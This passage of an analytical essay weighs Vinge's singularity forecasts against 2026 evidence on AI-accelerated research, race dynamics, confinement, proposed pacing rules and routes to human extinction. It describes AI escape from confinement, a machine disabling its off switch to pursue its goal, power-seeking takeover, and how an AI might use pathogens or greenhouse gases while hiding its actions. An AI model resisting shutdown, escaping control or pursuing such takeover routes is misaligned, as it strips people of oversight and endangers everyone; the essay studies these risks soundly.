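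METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Taken at face value, this share and the size of the speed-up imply that AI adds about 0.7 to a previous pace of 1, so it accounts for somewhat less than two-fifths of Anthropic's current progress. Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for such estimates. In a review earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people answer such questions unreliably.

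The November estimate also has weaknesses. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

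Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when progress, plausibly because of AI, is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

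The acceleration compounds if and only if λ exceeds β. A single doubling of the pace is consistent with runaway acceleration, but also with one large gain from good coding assistants, after which progress settles at the new rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen after AI had taken over all the research, when people could no longer fill in for whatever the machines did badly.

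### Vinge's dates and signs

As of December 2026, four years remain in Vinge's 2005 to 2030 range for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Cotra's extrapolation falls within that range. So does the forecast in *Automating AI Research* by Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. Vinge's range looks far better now than most thirty-year technology forecasts do near their end, though neither Cotra's forecast nor Clark's proves him right.

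In 1998 Vinge also named some signs to watch for. If programmers kept building large systems by conventional, deterministic engineering, he would bet that projects would collapse under their own complexity and superhuman intelligence would not arrive. If the most powerful hardware began to run software built by non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought the singularity was probably coming. He guessed that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms, and he expected people to trust such software with their lives, as they have trusted animals. In 2005 he added that programming might come to resemble training or teaching.

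This sign has appeared. Developers train a language model instead of writing the rules by which it answers questions. They adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, in a neural network, a structure loosely modelled on the brain, until it predicts text well. They then train it further by rewarding good answers. The model can answer the same question differently each time. Conventional programs still run the training and manage the data, but the model's abilities come from the training. Vinge's joke about researchers "tweaking some parameters" is now close to a literal description of the work.

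The sign was less decisive than Vinge hoped, because his half-joking law for the opposite future also fits the facts fairly well. Under that law, software improves only with the logarithm of its hardware. Researchers now routinely plot the ability of language models against the logarithm of training compute and get roughly a straight line. Vinge had expected such a law to halt progress, but progress has continued so far because companies have kept multiplying their computing power and have found ways to get more from it.

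Another of Vinge's signs was that the most effective research groups would no longer be severely short of scientists and engineers. Automated researchers would end these shortages, and METR's estimate suggests that this has begun at Anthropic. Vinge also listed lasting unemployment caused by technology.

Vinge's expectation of a complete surprise has held up less well. Evaluators are measuring the acceleration of AI research as it happens, and at least one company has defined in advance what would count as dramatic acceleration. But evaluators may not be able to predict from the pace of research when a particular model will gain a dangerous ability.

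### What people would have time to do

In a takeoff of hours or days, people would have only the safeguards they had already built. The machine's goals, the limits on its access and any means of shutting it down would have to work the first time. Researchers might not realise what had happened until it was over, and no government could decide anything in time.

A takeoff of months would give people inside the company time to notice and respond. They could stop a training run, or study one model before using it to build the next. Outsiders would struggle to keep up, because METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment and the sixth doubling in the accelerating case above takes about nine. A similar assessment would be out of date before it was finished. Forethought warns that rules based on computing power would fail too, because better software would let companies build dangerous systems with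 less computing power. It recommends monitoring companies' research and the systems they use internally, and putting strong safeguards in place before AI takes over the research.

In a soft takeoff lasting several years, developers could test each generation of machines and correct the next, and legislatures could pass laws and amend them after seeing the results. People could also learn from serious accidents that did not kill everyone. A soft takeoff would be safer, probably mainly because mistakes would be more likely to come one at a time, with some chance to recover in between.

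Even a soft takeoff could leave little time to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider "a century in a decade", in which AI compresses a hundred years of technical progress into ten. They list AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power among the challenges of such a period. A law that took five years to negotiate would arrive after half a century's worth of technical progress. Only a transition spread over several decades would give schools, courts and voters about as much time to adapt as they had with earlier technologies.

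## Why competition may defeat bans, confinement and built-in rules

A transition spread over decades would give people time to adapt, but someone would have to keep it that slow. Vinge thought no one could, because competition would defeat bans, confinement and built-in rules.

### Bans

Vinge expected progress to continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". Novelists had imagined laws against building "a machine in the form of the mind of man", but he thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were too great for such laws to work.

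This argument works even if nobody wants superintelligence. A company wants software that designs chips more cheaply, and an army wants better targeting. Each step toward superintelligence is useful enough to justify itself. A legislator who wants to stop before the dangerous step must ban something useful after every earlier step has turned out fine.

Vinge said in Reason's interview *Superhuman Imagination* that, apart from their power to blow up the world, governments "would have a very hard time blocking the Singularity". He found it somewhat more plausible that they would pervert it.

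In 1998 Vinge sketched what he called a grim little story about two states with military programmes to build a superintelligence. Each believes that whoever gets there first wins permanently. They spy on each other with ever better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take very big chances. Vinge expected technical progress to survive most wars and physical disasters, but he thought this race might be "a real extinction event". Each state takes chances because it expects the other to, so neither has to be reckless by nature.

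### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of this situation. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's precautions matter. The model has four main quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and an upper limit µ.
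- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- **e** is the enmity between teams, from 0 (nobody minds who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is its skill, c, minus its level of precaution, s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between teams. The upper limit on skill, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

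Suppose two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1, have chosen the same safety level s, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. One team then lowers its safety level by a small amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, because its AI works with probability s and a rival's success is worth nothing. It therefore gains ε × s.
3. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. It therefore loses ε/2.
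4. The gain exceeds the loss whenever s is above ½, so both teams keep cutting until s = ½.

At that point neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams had taken every precaution, there would have been no risk, and each would still have had a 50% chance of winning. Racing cuts each team's chance of winning without a disaster to 25%.

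For n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(e × n), or total safety if this comes to 1 or more. The table shows the chance of disaster under this formula and under the corresponding formulas for better-informed teams.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
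| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. It is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill counts for more. More surprisingly, teams with no information are always the safest, and in two of the four cases they take no risk at all.

When every team knows how capable all the teams are, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it takes fewer precautions when its lead is narrow. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak. That becomes rare if skill matters a great deal, and adding teams can then reduce the risk.

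Vinge's spies would therefore have made the outcome in his story worse, at least compared with a race in which neither side knew how close it was. The model may also not cover his two states, because Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, where a team prefers a disaster to its rival's victory.

Nobody knows how to measure µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety work always slows a team down and that the first AI built determines the outcome for everyone. Still, it shows that a race can be very dangerous even when every team would rather avoid disaster. The danger may not be inevitable, since the risk depends on things people can influence. Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, building trust between nations, and favouring research paths where taking risks gains a team little.

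### Confinement

Vinge argues against confinement by imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its jailers. While a jailer spends one minute reading a message, the prisoner has nearly two years to prepare the next one. If the jailers meet for an hour to decide whether to trust it, the prisoner has 114 years to plan for either answer.

These numbers are less decisive than they look, because extra time does not give the prisoner extra information. It learns about its jailers only through the data link, and they decide what to send. Vinge's prisoner lives continuously for years, but jailers could stop a computer program between questions or restore an earlier copy that doesn't remember the last conversation.

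A machine that its owners switch off for most of the day loses most of the speed that made it valuable, and a competitor who leaves a similar machine running will get more out of it. Competition may therefore lead owners to loosen confinement that would otherwise have worked.

According to Vinge, Drexler thought that confinement would let people examine a superhuman machine's results and use them safely. This argument is most convincing where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how the machine produced it, and engineers can test a new alloy. The argument is much less convincing for advice on how to run a country or fight a war, where the only full test is to follow the advice.

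In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) later questioned whether people confining an AI would have to deal with only one system. He argued that writers on superintelligence usually imagine a mind pursuing its own goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services instead. The blog Bayesian Investor quotes a related point, apparently Drexler's own, that somebody dealing with many agents can consult one of them or its competitor, and that treating them all as one entity wrongly assumes this choice doesn't exist. People confining an AI could then ask a second system what is wrong with the first one's helpful advice.

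A second system's value as a check on the first depends largely on whether the two are independent. Two copies of the same model would probably miss the same problems, and might both try to escape. Systems from rival developers would be better checks, which is an unusual case of competition helping with control.

In 2026 several AI models under test broke into real outside systems after a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet. None of them had to persuade a human to let it out, so these cases provide little evidence about Vinge's thought experiment. But they show that confinement depends on how well people set it up, and people in a race have less time to check their work.

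Competition may also make confinement hard to maintain. Companies increasingly sell AI agents that act for their users, writing to files and interacting with other people's systems. A confined system that is only allowed to answer questions for human inspection could not do this work, and many customers would not want it.

### Whether safe rules cost sales

Machines with strict safety rules will lose out to what Vinge called "the unfettered versions" only if the rules reduce the machines' ability and buyers notice and care.

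Some rules make a product better. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, a commenter on the race model argued that developers have a reason to make their systems safe in at least some respects, because otherwise the systems will not work well in the real world. A programming assistant that deletes files or fakes its test results is both less safe and less useful, so competition should favour rules against such behaviour.

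The incentives are much weaker for dangers that buyers cannot see. A customer cannot tell whether a well-behaved model would still behave well with more power, and would probably not pay extra for the months of research needed to find out. Refusals are even worse for sales, because they turn away customers who wanted to pay for what the model refuses to do.

Anthropic is perhaps the best test so far, because it has made safety part of its strategy. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its existence a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that good practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies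 they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei obviously benefits if people believe this account. He also concedes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, so safety has put it at some disadvantage. Still, Anthropic has become one of the leading AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Vinge's prediction.

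When Anthropic showed further caution in late November by pausing the release of its next AI model, its shares jumped, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports a rise of about 8% in early trading. One morning's share price is weak evidence that investors accept caution, and shareholders may have been hoping for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals too. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

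Safer models have not clearly lost out, but companies have mostly adopted rules that customers like or hardly notice. Vinge was thinking of rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe, which might make a product much less capable. Nobody has yet tested whether rules that strict would survive competition.

### Nuclear and biological restraint

Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, argues that humankind should not build human-level or stronger machines unless they can be shown to be reliably stable and obedient. But he thinks the logic of arms races will be hard to resist. Although people have held back from dangerous technologies before, he thinks, based on the historical record, that "we shouldn't bank on" restraint.

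Attempts to pause risky research have a mixed record. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely respected it until the following year, when participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. Many people now want a similar pause for AI, but this one lasted only months and involved a small community of academics with little money at stake.

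The treaty banning biological weapons, which opened for signature in 1972, fits Vinge's argument less well. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, much as the argument would predict, but the programme brought no decisive advantage. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969 and did not lose the Cold War for lack of one. Military planners had long doubted how useful germs would be in battle, which made the weapons easier to renounce.

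Nuclear weapons were far more useful to the states that had them. Only nine countries have them, although many more could build them, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands. In the Reason interview, Vinge called 1970 to 1990 a "narrow passage", when states might have used those weapons within days. Nuclear restraint has done more to limit the number of competitors than to stop the leaders from competing. In the race model, having fewer teams lowers the risk, but two hostile teams are enough for a 50% chance of disaster.

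Training the most powerful AI models takes large data centres full of scarce chips, which inspectors could count as nuclear inspectors count the machines that enrich uranium. Counting chips will become less useful if better software lets developers do more with fewer of them, and a finished model is far easier to copy than a warhead. Unlike a bomb, which earns nothing for its owner, each improvement in AI can also bring in money straight away.

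The historical cases contradict Vinge's claim that a prohibition merely hands the technology to someone else. They are weaker evidence that companies and states will forgo something as profitable as AI for long. Vinge also claims that the singularity will happen if it can, but he sets no deadline. A ban that held for thirty years and then collapsed would not prove him wrong, but it could give people much of the extra time that a soft takeoff would give them.

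### The 2026 proposals to slow down

The main proposals in 2026 aimed to control the pace of AI development without stopping it. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The letter matters for Vinge's argument because its signatories were building the technology and would have benefited most from going faster.

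In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because trying to learn about dangerous models from the ones available then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were capable enough to learn from, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

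According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down.

Sacks is right that any company can slow down alone, but the race model suggests this might achieve little. In the two-team example above, if one team switches to total safety and the other carries on as before, the cautious team's chance of winning drops from 50% to 12.5%, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. Companies that agreed to slow down together could do much better, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Antitrust law, for example, generally forbids competitors from agreeing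 to hold back their products.

Anthropic has since shown roughly how far one company will go to slow itself down. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei, the chief executive, as saying that "a six-week delay is very substantial". The 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. He describes the company's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

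The waiting period is one of five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed on 30 November. Parekh summarises the others as risk assessments before training and internal use, compulsory testing by government or licensed third parties who could block a model, evaluators inside the companies, and thresholds that would hold back any model whose safety had not kept up with its ability. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He agrees with Vinge that a ban would fail, but not that people therefore have little say over how fast the technology arrives.

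On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a way to keep people in charge, but also praises competition for driving progress and preventing concentration of power.

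OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. A shared number would make an agreement easier to check, but some training makes a model more capable while barely changing its score. Constantin points out that the proposal does not set an initial limit, name anyone to enforce the rules or explain what would happen to a company that broke them. Without these, a company that expected others to cheat would have the same reason to hurry as before.

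If the race model is right, such yardsticks and outside evaluators could make a race more dangerous by showing rivals how close they are to each other. But rivals cannot rely on an agreement that nobody can check, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy makes trust harder. Evaluators could reduce the problem by reporting whether a company had kept its promises without publishing how capable its unreleased models were.

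Congress has been slower than the companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members had made three major proposals by early December, but none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most of the measures in one proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would not take effect for 18 months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation's prospects to improve when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may resist.

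Critics suspect the companies' motives. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that the companies want to cement their position and block newcomers. The suspicion is reasonable. Amodei's rules would spare most small firms because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but a newcomer would come under them just as it became a serious rival. Even if the rules helped incumbents, they could still make the race less dangerous.

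A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, if every developer obeyed it, would limit self-improvement to about four to six generations a year. AI might still advance very fast, but the cycles could not keep getting shorter, as they must in a runaway. A company could try to get around this by making each generation a much bigger step, which is presumably one reason Amodei also wants thresholds based on ability.

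The wait would be much less effective if it applied only in America. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. If Chinese developers did not wait, and did not depend on American models for their progress, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three generations and a twelve-month lead after four to six. Amodei therefore wants to keep restrictions on chip exports while seeking an agreement with China. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This could help each government learn of the other's accidents, but not check whether the other was waiting.

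## How the transition could end in human extinction

A race to build superhuman machines could produce one that nobody controls, but extinction would need a further cause. Vinge raised the possibility of extinction without giving a cause. Other writers have proposed three main ones: self-copying machines that consume the living world, a superintelligence with the wrong goal, and a machine economy that takes the land and energy people need to live.

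### Self-copying machines

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described assemblers, molecule-sized machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In his example, the number of assemblers doubles every 1,000 seconds, so one becomes nearly 69 billion in ten hours. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (reprinted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). This scenario became known as "gray goo".

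Gut bacteria in ideal conditions double about every twenty minutes, nearly as fast as Drexler's assembler, but their growth is limited because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. The scenario depends on a replicator that can feed on almost anything outdoors while nothing can feed on it. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote, listed what such a device would have to fit into one tiny package: a means of moving around, a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light, a complete set of blueprints with computers to read them, a metabolism that turns random chemicals into simple feedstock, and the machinery to build with that feedstock. A factory using molecular machinery needs very little of this, and its parts would do nothing if unplugged.

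Heat is another obstacle. Freitas calculated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only around 4 °C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner.

By 2004 Drexler himself considered accidents a much smaller danger than weapons. He now thought that even very productive molecular manufacturing did not need machines that copy themselves in the open, and that people could build such machines only "with great difficulty and little incentive". He expected weapons to be easier to make and to attract more money. The Center saw "absolutely no risk" of making gray goo by accident.

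Bostrom had also ranked accidents lower, because engineers could make replicators depend on a rare chemical, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that any mutation would stop them working. He was less sure that anyone would insist on these precautions in a military programme. He pointed out that states could have used nuclear technology only in reactors, but they built large arsenals and put them on hair-trigger alert, which created a risk of accidental war.

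Bostrom roughly ranked the ways in which intelligent life from Earth might suddenly end. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it. Building one would not require rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could look for, and two rival states might each have strong reasons to strike first.

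This argument rests on the gap between attack and defence, which Freitas and Merkle challenged. They thought effective countermeasures were feasible but would take a lot of work, and that a general ban on research would mainly stop responsible groups from developing them. They preferred a ban on replicators that forage for themselves. The computer scientist Bill Joy thought the proposed shield was so dangerous that he could not imagine anyone deploying it.

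The Center thought gray goo had essentially no military or commercial value, and only limited value to terrorists. It worried more about blackmailers, and about hobbyists who might release it for fun, as some people do with computer viruses.

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that nobody could, because the machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. In more recent writing about extinction, replicators appear mostly as something a superintelligence might invent, so the superintelligence's goals matter more than the replicators.

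### A machine with the wrong goal

In 2002, Bostrom briefly described a scenario in which programmers give a superintelligence the wrong goal. People ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Nobody wants anyone dead, but the programmers have merely made a subgoal, getting the answer, into the machine's highest goal.

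Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, turned such stories into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he also argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The argument runs as follows:

1. People build a machine that is far better than they are at planning towards goals.
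2. Its goals differ from the ones they meant to give it.
3. Whatever its goals are, it can achieve them better with more matter, energy and computing power, and worse if someone switches it off or rewrites them.
4. People use the same resources and can reach the switch, so they are in its way.
5. It is able to remove them, and does.

A machine could have a reason to disable its off switch even without an instinct for survival. Suppose it has a 90% chance of solving its problem if it keeps running, and there is a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off before it can finish. Its overall chance of success is 81%. Disabling the switch raises this to 90%, and if its only goal is to solve the problem, it has no reason to leave the switch alone.

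In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine with a seemingly harmless goal, such as making exactly one park bench, could still use more and more resources if it tried to make success as likely as possible. It could always count the benches again, check its sensors, or build a defence against whatever might destroy the bench. A machine that stopped once success was likely enough would be much safer. The argument therefore assumes a machine that keeps maximising something, even if only the probability of success.

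*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proved a version of the third step for simplified decision problems. Suppose a machine has four possible final outcomes, one reached by shutting down and three by staying on. If the outcomes are assigned values at random, the machine will choose to stay on in three cases out of four, because three of the four outcomes require it. The theorem applies to perfect optimisers with random goals. Developers do not pick goals at random, and training does not produce perfect optimisers, so Turner has since cautioned against applying the result to trained systems.

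In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the American philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a probability for each claim in a similar chain, assuming that the earlier claims were true.

| Claim about the years to 2070 | Probability | All claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build very capable machines that plan strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
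| Safe machines are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe machines seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A reader in 2026 who considers the first two claims certain gets about 10% from his other figures unchanged. His lowest numbers are for the difficulty of building safe machines and for the damage growing until people cannot recover, and most of the dispute is about those two. His argument ends with people losing power, which they might survive.

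In 1998 Yudkowsky expected superintelligent minds to find the ultimate good and pursue it, but he now expects them to kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and that good behaviour in training doesn't show what goals a system will pursue once it has options it never had there.

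Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet food because sugar was useful energy. People then invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, a machine trained to please its users might end up wanting something that resembles a pleased user only in some respects, as sucralose resembles honey in sweetness. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would happen to any superintelligence built with methods like today's, and they want a worldwide halt to its development.

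Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends most on the claim that people will get only one try at giving a superhuman machine the right goal. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a superhuman machine with the wrong goal could prevent them from correcting it. In a review, MacAskill objected that developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results partway through and change course. He also thought that a machine could fall somewhat short of what people wanted without aiming to eliminate them, and that the book relies on a sudden leap in ability. If ability rises in small steps, developers can practise on machines that are too weak to do much harm. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this practice would carry over, because testing a machine that cannot take over doesn't show what it would do if it could. Both sides have a point, and which is right depends heavily on the speed of the transition.

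### Whether a superintelligence would spare people

An AI could take control from people and still let them live. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, thinks this fairly likely. A system that learned from human writing and approval might retain some slight concern for people, which could be enough because sparing them would use so few of the resources available to it. Earth, for example, receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. In *My Views on "Doom"* (2023), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%. Those figures imply roughly even odds that most people would survive a takeover.

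Yudkowsky replied with an analogy in *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024). The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had a fortune of about $170 billion. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune, yet Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. Similarly, a superintelligence would still have to want people to live before it would leave Earth even this small fraction of sunlight.

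The comparison is slightly unfair to Christiano, who supposes that the machine cares a little about people. Arnault might well give up $77 to save someone's life. People have also paid to protect many species they have no use for, although they have wiped out others without noticing. But slight concern might take an unwelcome form, such as keeping a small population in captivity, or storing records of people instead of keeping them alive.

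Sparing people might also require the machine to give up more than sunlight. At first, Earth would be its only source of factories and raw materials, so leaving most of the planet alone would slow its other projects. People who had built one superintelligence could also build a competitor, though disarming them would be enough to prevent this, without killing them. The outcome depends on whether training leaves the machine with some concern for people, and what kind, and nobody yet has a good way to find out.

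### Competition for land, energy and materials

People could also die out without any one machine taking over, as Moravec described in *Robot* (1999). He observed that biological species rarely survive an encounter with superior competitors. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries competing with one another would bid up the prices of matter, energy and space. People who could no longer afford what they needed to live would be "squeezed out of existence".

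In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a physical way humans could go extinct. Companies automate one job after another until machines run whole firms that trade mainly with each other. The firms grow quickly, and no one can stop them all. Each firm may be doing what its owners once asked for, but together they gradually use up or spoil things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen in the air.

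People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose a machine economy started at 20 terawatts and doubled its energy use every year by burning fuel or running fusion reactors. By a rough calculation, its heat would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight in a little over nine years, warming the surface by about 7 °C before counting any feedbacks. In less than 13 years the heat would equal the absorbed sunlight, and the warming would exceed 50 °C. At 2% growth a year, reaching that point would take more than four centuries. Solar power would add much less heat but would need large areas of land.

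The scenario's weakest assumption is that nobody keeps a share of resources for people. Moravec himself expected some respite, because governments collect taxes and do not leave everything to the market. People own the land today, and they have passed laws to protect air and water from their own industries. Machines might also find more energy and material in space. People would therefore first have to lose the power to enforce such laws, which could happen slowly and without violence. As in the wrong-goal scenario, people would die as a side effect of machines pursuing other aims.

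### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, studied whether an AI could kill everyone, rather than whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the lead author of *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by looking for ways an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill every human, not just nearly all of them.

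Nuclear war did not qualify as an extinction threat. Even if an AI launched all the warheads in the world, more than 12,000, at the places that would burn best, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all farmland with radiation.

Disease is a plausible cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but about one in every two million people. RAND thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them worldwide very quickly. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

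Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live.

An AI would have great trouble hiding the gas releases in RAND's scenario. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone was releasing CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, after finding that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. RAND's scenario needs more than ten thousand times as much gas. But the CFC-11 emissions had gone on for several years by then, and detecting a gas is easier than shutting down factories that a hostile AI controls.

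Vermeer writes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed. RAND concluded that an AI lacking any of them would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that has all four, perhaps unintentionally. He does not see this as a reason to stop AI development. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the worst greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more AI safety research.

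Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that the hard part for an AI is gaining control of the world. Once it had control, it would not need to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons on a false pretext, and if one attempt left survivors, it could try again. The isolated communities that save humanity in RAND's pandemic scenario would then only delay extinction. This is a good answer as long as the AI has permanent control, which the reply assumes and RAND's study was not designed to test.

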